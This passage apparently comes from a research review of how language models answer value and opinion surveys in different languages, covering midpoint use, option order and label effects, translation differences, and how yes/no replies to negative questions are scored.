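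This does not fully reconcile the studies, because their item averages also differ. In the October audit, people's average answer was 2.00 points higher on forward-keyed items than on reverse-keyed ones, but the median text-writing model's was only 1.20 points higher. The models' averages were therefore closer together than people's on the Lithuanian items, whereas they were further apart on the exercise items.

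Several differences between the studies could explain this. Without a midpoint, a model that would have chosen the middle has to take a side. The exercise items may also have more obvious approved answers, because most people know they are supposed to value exercise, while the approved attitude to a reorganisation at work is less clear. Some models in the October audit also seem to have misread reversed or negated items, which would bring the two averages closer together.

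The interviews are a less likely cause, because the models' averages were similar when the prompt contained only the research background. Including the interviews did make the answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude more varied. The remaining explanations are hard to separate, because there were 19 people and 15 items, and no experiment changed these features one at a time.

### Smaller differences between societies

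Models also understate differences between countries, which can look like midpoint responding on a larger scale. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours (such as flirting, singing or reading a newspaper) with ten situations. They used a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated each society's average rating and could answer with decimals.

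For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means the estimates vary across societies as much as the survey averages do. With English prompts, the average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49. Sampling error accounts for some of the variation in the survey averages, but correcting for it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey.

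Midpoint responding describes how one respondent's answers vary across items, whereas this ratio measures how the average rating for one item varies across societies. A model could rate reading a newspaper in a park at +2.3 and shouting in a library at −2.3 in every society. Both ratings would be near the ends of the scale, but neither would differ between societies.

Now suppose that a model pulled every rating towards the midpoint by the same factor k:

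estimate = midpoint + k × (survey average − midpoint)

Differences between societies and differences between scenarios within a society would both shrink to k times their real size. For GPT-5, the ratio was 0.49 between societies but 1.58 between scenarios, so no single k fits. The other three models showed the same pattern, with ratios between scenarios of 1.33 to 1.51. Within each society, the models exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, much as Zhang and colleagues' models exaggerated the contrast between popular and unpopular reasons to exercise.

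Changing the scale made little difference either. On a subset of 30 scenarios, the ratio was 0.39 to 0.46 with the original scale and 0.41 to 0.47 with a scale from 0 to 100. The study could not tell whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies or the prompts fail to draw it out.

### What local-language prompts changed

The researchers also asked about 16 societies in the languages of their surveys, using 30 scenarios. This increased the differences between societies in all four models:

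| Model | Ratio with English prompts | Ratio with local-language prompts | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 22% |

The shortfall is the distance from a ratio of 1. For Claude, it fell from 0.59 to 0.18, and 0.41/0.59 is about 69%.

Larger differences between societies are an improvement only if they match real differences. To check this, the researchers estimated how far a model's rating moved, on average, when the survey average moved by one point from one society to another. A value of 1 would mean that the model fully reproduced the real differences. For Claude, this value rose only from 0.33 to 0.45, although the overall spread between societies in its ratings doubled. Much of the extra spread therefore did not match real differences.

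A further experiment helps explain the spread. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, giving 16 combinations. If a language generally raises or lowers a model's ratings, it does so for all four countries, so the differences between them within that language stay the same. But when the model is asked about each country only in that country's language, these shifts add to the differences between countries.

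For GPT-5.4, the ratio was 0.36 in English and about the same on average when all four countries shared one of the other languages. It rose to 0.75 only when each country had its own language. The increase could come from local knowledge that only the local language brings out, or from GPT-5.4 rating behaviour more strictly in some languages than in others, whatever the country. The match with real differences improved by 0.16, but the standard error was also 0.16, so this result does not show which explanation is right.

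Claude's ratio, by contrast, rose by 0.39, from 0.41 in English to 0.80 when each country had its own language. But it rose by 0.23 even when all four countries shared one language other than English. A shared language can increase the differences between countries by making Claude spread its ratings more widely, but not by shifting all ratings up or down. The match with real differences did not improve.

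People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain the differences between their answers. None of the four models reproduced those differences, in either English or Arabic.

### The number of options and the strength of their labels

The shares of end-point and midpoint answers also depend on how many options the scale has. Someone who answered at random would choose an end point 40% of the time with five options, 33% with six and 29% with seven. They would choose the midpoint 20% of the time with five options and 14% with seven, while a six-point scale has no midpoint. A model that answered a five-point survey in Spanish and a seven-point one in Japanese could appear less extreme in Japanese for this reason alone.

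The mix of scales in the Lithuanian questionnaires does not explain the gap between models and people, since both had the same answer options. Random answers to all 68 items would have included about 37% end points and 19% midpoints. People chose end points somewhat less often than that and midpoints slightly more often, while the median text-writing model chose midpoints twice as often as random answering would.

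Models may match people less closely when items have more options. In the August audit, the median model's answers to the seven-point items had 0.47 of the human spread, compared with 0.55 for the five-point items on work performance. Models and people also differed most on the seven-point items. But all the seven-point items came from the questionnaire on work engagement, so the topic could be responsible instead. Weijters and colleagues found that people's answers also depend on the number and labelling of options.

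Removing the midpoint can turn a small difference between languages into a large one. A model that is almost undecided about a statement might lean slightly towards agreement in English and towards disagreement in Japanese. It would choose 3 in both languages on a five-point scale, but on a four-point scale it would have to choose "agree" in English and "disagree" in Japanese. Researchers who want to know whether a model avoids taking sides need to include a midpoint. They can then use the same items without a midpoint to see which way the model leans.

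Translated labels can also differ in strength, which can change whether a respondent chooses an end point. The Japanese word for "good", for example, can be stronger than the English one. If "very good" is the top option, a respondent whose judgment is slightly weaker than the English "very good" and who picks the closest label would choose the top option in English but the word for "good" in Japanese.

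Japanese respondents could seem to avoid the ends of the scale because the end labels are so strong, and a model that understood the labels correctly would do the same. So if a model's answers matched the Japanese pattern, that would not prove the model had learned a response style from Japanese text.

Scale labels that were stronger in some languages than in others may also have contributed to the results on everyday norms. The researchers had human translations of the scenarios but machine-translated the surrounding instructions, which described the ends of the scale as "extremely" inappropriate and appropriate. They checked the instructions by machine-translating them back into English, which can miss a difference in strength. If the Turkish phrase was weaker than the German one, a model might choose ratings near the ends of the scale more often in Turkish.

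Replacing the verbal labels with numbers would avoid differences in label strength between languages, but models might then misread which end of the scale is high, as they did in Wang's study. Researchers could more safely keep the labels, have native speakers rate their strength, and choose labels of similar strength in each language.

### Testing scale use by language

A direct test would measure whether the share of a model's answers at the end points or midpoint of the scale changes with the prompt language, and whether it changes in the same direction as among speakers of those languages. The two audits and the study of everyday norms do not include this comparison.

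The August audit comes closest, because it gave all 37 models the questionnaires in both English and Lithuanian, using 30 of the profiles. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. The difference between languages ranged from 0.13 points for gpt-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1. But the comparison covers only item averages. An average that drops from 4.0 to 3.7 could mean that the model chose the midpoint more often, disagreed more often or replaced some 5s with 4s.

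To test whether a model has inherited a response style from the text it learned from, the prompt would have to include no persona or country. Otherwise, in a Japanese survey for example, the model's knowledge of Japan would affect its answers along with any habit it had learned from Japanese text. The items should cover many unrelated topics, and the model's average opinion on them should be the same in the languages compared. Native speakers would answer the same items with the same labels.

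If models inherit national styles, they should choose the midpoint more often in Japanese and Chinese than in English, and in Chinese they should also avoid both ends of the scale. Spanish is less suitable for this test because its speakers differ so much in their use of end points that there is no single pattern for a model to match. Arabic is spoken in many countries, so researchers would first need to check whether its speakers share a style.

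Such a test would also need more items than most value questionnaires contain. Hamamura and colleagues found their widest gap in midpoint use between groups that chose the midpoint on 27% and 11.5% of items. If each item gives one independent answer, a researcher needs about 100 items in each language for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Detecting the gap in their better-controlled second study, about 19% against 15%, would take about 1,600 items. Using the same items in both languages would reduce these numbers. Repeating each question would help less, because models tend to give the same answer again.

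Changing the labels could show whether a difference between languages comes from an inherited response style or from the wording. If a model chooses fewer end points in Japanese because the Japanese for "very good" is such a strong expression, a weaker label should remove the difference. If the model has learned to avoid the ends of the scale, the difference should remain when the labels are equally strong.

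## Whether language matters more than option order and wording

Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language. To interpret a difference in scores between two languages, a researcher needs to know how much the score would change if only the wording or only the order of the options changed. Several studies have varied these features, and they disagree about how much of the difference is due to language itself.

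### Early tests of labels and order

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They used the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) as its answers. They also listed the answers in many orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order.

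Across all the orders, every answer appears beside the letter A equally often. A model that responded only to the content would therefore choose A in 1/k of cases, where k is the number of options. The researchers called any departure from this share "A-bias". A model that chose A 70% of the time on a two-option question would have an A-bias of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the option labeled A, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which answer came first in the question about sex. When the researchers averaged over the orders, models without instruction training gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question, so they seemed most similar to whichever group had the most evenly spread answers.

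In another early study, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 44-item personality questionnaire in 2,500 settings. These covered every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. For each instruction, wording, language, label and order, they compared the average trait scores with those from all other settings. Only 7 of the 135 comparisons showed a difference of more than 0.15 points on the five-point scale.

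Those averages obscure the effect of combining certain languages with one answer format. The researchers identified 77 settings (3%) with unusual personality scores. Nearly all were in Arabic or Chinese and used numeric labels, with 1 as the strongest agreement. A researcher who used only that format could have found a large difference between Arabic and English that was absent with letter labels or a reversed scale. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was worse at connecting numbers with their descriptions in Arabic and Chinese.

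### Eight languages and 120 orders

Labat and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the effects of language and option order. They tested whether models are "polyglots", which answer the same way in every language, or "multitudes", whose answers change with the language.

The researchers took their questions from an archive of survey questionnaires that professional survey teams had already translated. The archive's software had paired some of the translations incorrectly. In one file, the English version repeated the instruction "Please indicate how much confidence you have in..." before an item on the United Nations, and the Portuguese version did not, so the software paired the English instruction with the Portuguese name of the United Nations and left the English name unpaired. The researchers checked whether each pairing recurred in other files, used a language model to compare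 meanings, and inspected about 500 doubtful cases by hand. This gave them 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

The experiment used the 24 questions with five-point scales. Fifteen measured agreement with a statement, and nine measured concern about a group, such as neighbours or immigrants. Each question had 720 versions in each of the eight languages, including all 120 option orders, for a total of 5,760.

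More than thirty open models first answered ten of the questions. The researchers continued with the seven that gave their most common answer to a question more than 40% of the time on average, twice the rate expected from random choice. All seven had been trained to follow instructions. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer in 59% of versions, or 77% when the researchers counted strong and mild answers on the same side as one answer.

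### How much the language reveals about the answer

The researchers measured the effect of each feature with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the response R and a feature X, such as the language, is:

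I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X)

H(R) is the entropy of all the answers together, and H(R | X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known.

Suppose a model agrees with a statement in half of all prompts and disagrees in the other half, so the entropy of its answers, H(R), is 1 bit. In four of the eight languages it agrees 90% of the time, and in the other four it agrees 10% of the time. Within any one language, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so language provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

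A feature with many possible values can seem informative by accident, because each value covers only a few prompts. The researchers therefore also calculated a normalised version:

NMI = 2 × I(R; X) / (H(R) + H(X))

Eight equally frequent languages have an entropy of 3 bits, and 120 equally frequent orders have an entropy of 6.91 bits. In the example, the normalised value for language is 2 × 0.53/(1 + 3) = 0.27. If order provided the same 0.53 bits, its normalised value would be 2 × 0.53/(1 + 6.91) = 0.13.

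The averages over the 24 questions were:

| Model | Language (bits) | Order (bits) | Language, normalised | Order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
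| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

The kind of symbol and the end of the prompt mattered much less, providing at most 0.032 bits. Order was more informative than language in four of the seven models before normalisation, but language was the most informative factor in all seven afterwards.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B show why the ranking changes. Its answers on the five-point scale had an average entropy of 1.49 bits, so the normalised value is about 2 × 0.187/(1.49 + 3) = 0.083 for language and about 2 × 0.211/(1.49 + 6.91) = 0.050 for order. Order provides slightly more information than language, but the formula divides it by a number almost twice as large.

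Normalising in this way probably exaggerates how far language leads, because it lowers the value for order whether or not its information is due to chance. Each order appears in only 48 of the 5,760 prompts, while each language appears in 720. Even if the answers were random, order would appear to provide about 0.03 to 0.06 bits, depending on how many of the five options the model used, and language less than 0.01. After subtracting these amounts, language is level with order or somewhat ahead in all seven models, but in most of them its value is well below twice that of order.

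Language's lead over option order also depends on which models are tested. In Llama 3.1 70B without instruction training, order contributed 0.930 bits and language 0.015 on the first ten questions. The instruction-trained Gemma 2 27B also depended more on order than on language (0.349 bits against 0.086), and the ranking was the same after normalisation.

Even a high value for language does not prove that a model holds different opinions in different languages. Suppose a model chooses "agree" in 80% of English prompts but always picks the last option in Czech. Across all 120 orders of the five options, its Czech answers will be spread evenly. The language will then provide a lot of information about the answer, even though the Czech answers express no opinion.

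### Items that split by language and items that do not

The most common answer in each language is a better guide to whether a model changes sides, and on some items the models hardly ever did. In all eight languages, all seven models disagreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Apart from one neutral result on each item, they also agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and that they would give part of their income to prevent pollution. Apart from two neutral results, they disagreed that there are more important things to do in life than protect the environment.

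The four items with the most language information were about work and family. The table shows in how many languages each model most often agreed, was neutral or disagreed.

| Model | One needs a job to develop one's talents | Adult children have a duty to care for an ill parent | Work should always come first | Having children is a duty to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 / 0 / 1 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 6 |
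| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 / 4 / 1 | 5 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 5 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4 / 2 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 5 / 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 4 / 3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 1 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 5 | 2 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |

Neither hypothesis therefore describes all of a model's answers. Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless gave them firm answers about discrimination and the environment in every language, but did not settle their answers about work and family. This would explain the consensus, but not why the answers to the other items depend on the language.

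Indecision alone doesn't explain why language matters more on the work and family items either. Language, like a pull towards "yes" or "no", should have more effect where a model is undecided and its answers vary most. But the models' answers varied just as much on the statement that many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated as on the statement that work should come first (both had an average entropy of 1.34 bits on a three-point scale). Language provided 0.20 bits of information about answers to the first and 0.39 about answers to the second. Something about the work and family items, or their translations, therefore makes language matter more.

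Models trained on similar text show only partly similar differences between languages. If these differences reflected the values of each language's speakers, they should be similar across such models. Llama 3.1 70B agreed in all eight languages that there is a duty to care for an ill parent, while the smaller Llama model disagreed in five.

The design limits what these splits can show. All eight languages are European, so the results may not hold for Chinese or Arabic. The researchers used only first-token reading, and the written replies might have differed. Each question had one translation per language and no paraphrases, so the study cannot separate the effect of a language from that of its translator's choices. Some questions also changed in content because they named the country of the survey. The British version, for example, asked about elderly people in Great Britain.

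### Reversing the scale

Most of the 120 orders are scrambled in ways that no survey would use. A more realistic change is to list the options from agreement to disagreement instead of the other way round. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on English questions from the World Values Survey. They either told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives, or used OpinionGPT, an existing set of versions of the model, each further trained on posts from online forums for one group.

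The researchers reversed the options in half of the prompts and converted all answers to a 0-to-1 scale on which a given answer had the same value in both orders. Reversing the options moved the average answer by about 0.20, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The shift ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 with the instruction and from 0.13 to 0.30 with the extra training. In every group, the model favoured options near the end of the list.

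If two language versions of a questionnaire listed the options in opposite directions, Phi-3-mini's average answers could differ by almost a point with no change in opinion. Using the same direction in both languages would remove that problem only if the model's tendency to choose later options were equally strong in both. Williams and colleagues mixed the two directions in their main analysis, which is safer than using one. The effect may differ in size in current models, since Phi-3-mini has under four billion parameters and the study tested no other model family.

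### New translations and new wordings

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* kept the answer format fixed and varied the statements. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large each answered the Political Compass four times in English, Spanish and French. They also answered machine-translated versions, as well as versions reworded by machine-translating the official ones into German and back.

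The table below uses their figures to compare the effect of language directly with the effect of wording. The second column gives the average absolute difference between two languages across the five models. The other columns give the average amount by which that difference changed with the new translations or the rewording. All figures are in points on axes from −10 to 10.

| Comparison | Difference with official versions | Change with new translations | Change with rewording |
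|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English, economic | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Spanish and English, social | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| French and English, economic | 1.81 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| French and English, social | 2.02 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Repeating the same questionnaire would also change the results somewhat, because the software drew the answers at random. For Spanish and English, the variation between runs suggests changes of up to about 0.4 points on the economic axis and 0.2 on the social axis. The new translations therefore had little effect beyond chance in most comparisons. Rewording had a larger effect on the economic axis, where it changed the Spanish–English differences by more than their original size. On the social axis, language mattered more than wording, especially in French.

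Much of the French result comes from GPT-3.5, which moved from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French on the economic axis, and from −3.9 to 0.3 on the social axis. The other four models shifted much less, mostly in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5's large shift persisted with both the new translation and the rewording, so a few odd French sentences cannot explain it. But a tendency that appeared only in French, such as agreeing with most statements, would also persist through those changes. To rule it out, the researchers would have needed to reverse the statements or the options.

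The language of the test also changed how the five models ranked against one another. On each axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order between English and Spanish or French. About five would switch if the rankings in two languages were unrelated, so the English ranking did little to predict the other two. On the social axis, however, only one pair switched order between Spanish and French.

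Some of the reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. For instance, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English. All four reversals on the economic axis came from a larger move by Mistral Large, which was the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish. Three of these four also appeared with the machine translation.

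On a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large all scored further left on economic questions in Spanish than in English. Only Mistral Large had clearly shifted that way on the official Political Compass, and GPT-3.5's shift to the right on the Compass did not reappear. A language difference measured with one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how the same model's answers would differ on another.

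### Errors and differences in translation

Translation can change the meaning of answer options as well as statements. When Huang and colleagues prepared their Korean questionnaire, Google Translate turned the option for agreeing a little into one that meant "hardly agree". The researchers noticed and corrected the error. Otherwise, a response of "hardly agree" would have been scored as agreeing a little, and the questionnaire would have had no option for slight agreement.

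Some items in the official Spanish Political Compass also differ in meaning from the English originals. In *Language Non-Invariance*, the researchers compared all 62 items before looking at any answers and marked ten as different. Those ten accounted for 17% of the total item-by-item differences on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. This is close to their 16% share of the questionnaire, so the visible changes in meaning do not seem to have had an outsized effect. Leaving them out did not change the direction of any clear Spanish–English shift.

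Agreement between two translations is reassuring but not conclusive. The shifts with official and machine translations correlated at .94 or higher, but each correlation rests on only five models, and including GPT-3.5 raises some of the correlations considerably. Without it, the correlation for French and English on the economic axis falls from above .98 to about .85. Both translations also started from the same English text, so if a language has no exact equivalent for an English expression, even two good translations may depart from the original in the same way.

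### Why another study found few differences

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* found hardly any differences between models' political opinions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The choice of models cannot fully explain the conflict, because GPT-3.5 was in both studies. It had the largest shifts between languages on the Political Compass, but its answers to statements from voting-advice websites differed significantly between languages on at most two of eight policy issues.

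The way the researchers combined the answers may explain more. They used six versions of each of the 239 statements: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement of the opposite view. They combined these with six instructions and both orders of "agree" and "disagree", making 72 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt 30 times and averaged the results.

Presenting the options in both orders cancels a preference for the first or last option. The reversed statements partly cancel acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content. Agreement counts in favour of a policy in four versions of a statement and against it in two, so acquiescence has only (4 − 2)/6, or a third, of its usual effect on the average. If GPT-3.5's shift in French came partly from response style, this design would have removed much of that part. The Political Compass study repeated one wording at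 a time in a fixed format, so any such effect remained in the score.

The studies also used different answer scales. Changing an answer from "agree" to "strongly agree" moves the score on the Political Compass, but the voting-advice study offered only "agree" and "disagree". The conflict is therefore compatible with the stable-judgment explanation.

Differences in the statistics may have made the conflict look larger than it is. The main analysis of the voting-advice statements looked for language effects that hold across models. Such an analysis would also have found almost no Spanish–English difference on the economic axis of the Political Compass, where the differences averaged 0.80 points in absolute size but only 0.05 once leftward and rightward shifts cancelled out.

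The researchers also tested each model separately, but they used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the answers in each language as independent groups, even though every language had the same statements. Opinions vary much more from one statement to another than between two versions of the same statement, so a test that doesn't match answers by statement can easily miss a small difference between languages. The Political Compass study compared each item with its own translation.

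The voting-advice study also excluded models with unstable answers, which probably contributed as well. The source of the statements matters too. The other versions of the Political Compass were all translated from English, so any effect that translation tends to have on the strength of the statements would make English differ from the other languages. The voting-advice statements came from several countries, and each language had some originals and some translations. Answers to originals and translations differed significantly on some issues, and the main analysis accounted for this.

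These explanations suggest that much of the difference between Western European languages comes from the questionnaire and the way a model answers it, but they do not account for all of it. The voting-advice study still found more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English after averaging over the 72 prompts. Labat and colleagues fully balanced the option order, and their models' answers on work and family still changed sides in some languages. Their study had no paraphrases or reversed statements, however, so translation and acquiescence could still explain those splits.

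Differences may be larger among languages that have less in common. In *Language Non-Invariance*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave the Political Compass to 15 models in 33 languages and also told the models to answer as citizens of various countries. Changing the language moved the results about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality. But the researchers used only one machine translation for each language, so the translations could have caused the shift. Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) used official translations in 14 languages to test seven open models. Larger models gave significantly different results for more pairs of languages.

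## How a reply becomes a score in different languages and scripts

### "Yes" and "no" after a negative question

A person who does not agree with something can answer the question "Do you not agree?" with "No", meaning "No, I do not agree", or with "Yes", meaning "Yes, that is right, I do not agree". Linguists call the first answer polarity-based, because the word matches the speaker's own position, and the second truth-based, because the word confirms the negative sentence. They usually describe English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based, although English speakers use both. German and French also have a word for contradicting a negative, so a person who does agree can answer *doch* in German or *si* in French.

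| Speaker's view | Polarity-based | Truth-based | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | yes | no | *doch* | *si* |
| Does not agree | no | yes | *nein*, sometimes *ja* | *non* |

For negative questions, a scoring rule that counts "yes" as agreement reverses every truth-based answer. If a model followed the usual convention in each language, the same judgment would receive opposite scores in Japanese and English.

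### Reading the same reply twice

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* tested this with 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each prompt contained a short story about someone's behaviour and a request for a moral judgment. The study used up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French.

The researchers asked every question with each of two opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right". Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and some were negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). Others included both terms ("wrong or right?") or added "or not". The researchers also varied the kind of answer they requested: a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with "yes" or "no", or a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

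They then scored the sentences that started with "yes" or "no" in two ways. The first was a fixed rule based only on the first word, which counted "yes", *doch* and *si* as affirming the term in the question. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 judged what the whole sentence asserted. If a model answers the negative question about Finn with "No, what Finn did was wrong", the rule scores the answer as "not wrong" and the judge scores it as "wrong".

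The two scores disagreed for 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The researchers compared scores for each story to find out whether the negative questions had also changed the models' judgments. A story's score is the share of clear replies that take a particular side, averaged over the two opposite wordings. A model's scores on all the stories in one language form one of 48 profiles.

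Scoring the same replies to negative questions by their first word and by the whole sentence produced profiles with a median correlation of only 0.67. The whole-sentence profiles correlated at 0.94 with profiles from sentences that the models wrote without having to start with "yes" or "no". The models had therefore made nearly the same judgments in both formats, and only the relation between the first word and the rest of the sentence had changed.

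Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies and was also one of the eight models tested, which could be a problem. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 agreed with its labels on 95.5% and 97.2% of the replies they checked. Native readers agreed on 95.5% of 400 replies in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but nobody checked the Korean and French replies by hand. When the first word and the sentence conflicted after a negative question, three more careful judges sided with the sentence in 93–96% of cases. After plain questions they did so only about half the time, so the 3.3% probably understates how reliable the first word is there.

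### The meaning of "yes" in six languages

The usual description of English and Japanese did not predict the models' answers well. The table shows how often the first word of the reply followed the polarity-based convention, judging by what the rest of the sentence asserted. 100% means that "yes" always affirmed the term in the question, and 0% means that it always confirmed the negative.

| Form of question | English | French | German | Chinese | Korean | Japanese |
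|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think … was wrong?" | 99% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 77% | 80% |
| "Wasn't … wrong?" | 97% | 91% | 58% | 21% | 41% | – |
| "Do you not agree with …?" | 22% | 78% | 59% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

In English, "yes" to "Don't you think it was wrong?" almost always meant that the model thought it was wrong, but "yes" to "Do you not agree?" usually meant that the model did not agree. In Japanese, the models mostly gave polarity-based answers to the first form, although linguists describe Japanese as truth-based. The forms are not exact equivalents across languages, since the Chinese version of the last one includes an adverb that makes the question rhetorical. Even so, the form mattered at least as much as the language.

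The polarity-based share also varied by model, from 1% to 50% on the last English form. On the Japanese question "Do you not oppose?", Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 mostly gave polarity-based answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly gave truth-based ones. A researcher therefore cannot fix the problem by reversing "yes" and "no" for a whole language.

Human speakers vary in similar ways, depending on the construction and the context. But the study has no human answers to the same questions about the same stories, so it cannot show whether the models learned these conventions from speakers of each language.

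### The preference for "no"

Plain questions avoid the ambiguity of negative ones, but they do not remove every answering habit. The researchers measured keying bias, the part of a yes/no score that depends on which of two opposite terms the question names. Keying bias is half of b, Huang's measure of the preference for "yes" in English. It averaged −0.11, so the models answered "yes" to about 39% of the plain questions instead of 50%.

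All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no". The model averages ran from −0.05 for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol to −0.19 for Qwen3.8. Particular pairings of model and language accounted for 56% of the variation, so a single correction for each language or for each model would not remove most of it. After negative questions, the first-word rule reversed the direction of the bias in 19 of the 48 combinations.

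Lettered statements avoid "yes" and "no" but have smaller biases of their own. The models leaned slightly towards the statement listed second (+0.05) and towards the one containing the term named in the question (+0.08). Swapping the order of the statements balances out the first bias, but balancing out the second requires asking both versions of the question.

### Whether a profile belongs to the model or the language

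The study also compared the profiles with one another, using lettered answers to plain questions. If models mainly reproduced the values of each language's speakers, different models should give similar answers in the same language. If each model had its own stable judgments, its profiles should be similar across languages.

| Profiles compared | Average correlation | Average difference in story score |
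|---|---|---|
| Same model, different languages | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Different models, same language | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Different models and languages | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Compared with pairs of profiles that shared neither model nor language, the correlation was 0.09 higher for pairs that shared a model but only 0.02 higher for pairs that shared a language. This supports the stable-judgment explanation. The advantage of sharing a model disappeared on stories about clear violations, which every model condemned.

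In the study's best-known result, 39 of the 48 profiles most resembled a profile of the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. This is less decisive than it looks because the researchers first subtracted the average score for each story in each language. That removes anything all the models do alike in a language, including any values they share with its speakers. Without the subtraction, the count was 25, still far above chance.

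Even after the subtraction, the count was only 15 with free sentences. This may be partly because 81% of the free-sentence scores were 0 or 1, compared with 49% of the letter scores, which leaves less detail to distinguish models. The stories also cover only some of the topics in value surveys. Labat and colleagues found the largest differences between languages on work and family, and we may learn little about those topics from moral stories about individual acts.

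### The most likely letter and the written answer

First-token reading takes the most probable option symbol at the start of the reply as the answer. This can fail because, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out, a reply may start with a phrase like "My answer is". The option symbols then share the remaining probability at the first position, and the most probable of them may not be the one the model would go on to write. One remedy is to supply the phrase and read the probabilities after it. For a comparison between languages, the phrase would have to be equally natural in each.

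Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, found that first-token probabilities agreed closely with the answers in models' written replies under favourable conditions. Four models answered World Values Survey questions in English while playing members of different demographic groups, and the prompt included three examples of one-letter answers. The average similarity between the first-token probabilities and the answers in 100 sampled replies was 0.980, where 1 means identical.

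The design almost guarantees this agreement. If a model replies with a single letter and the software samples at a temperature of 1, the sampled letters come from the same probabilities that first-token reading uses. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that the models followed the format. It does not show that they would give the same answer in a longer reply, or that they follow the format equally well in the Chinese, Arabic and Spanish prompts that Jian and colleagues used elsewhere in the study.

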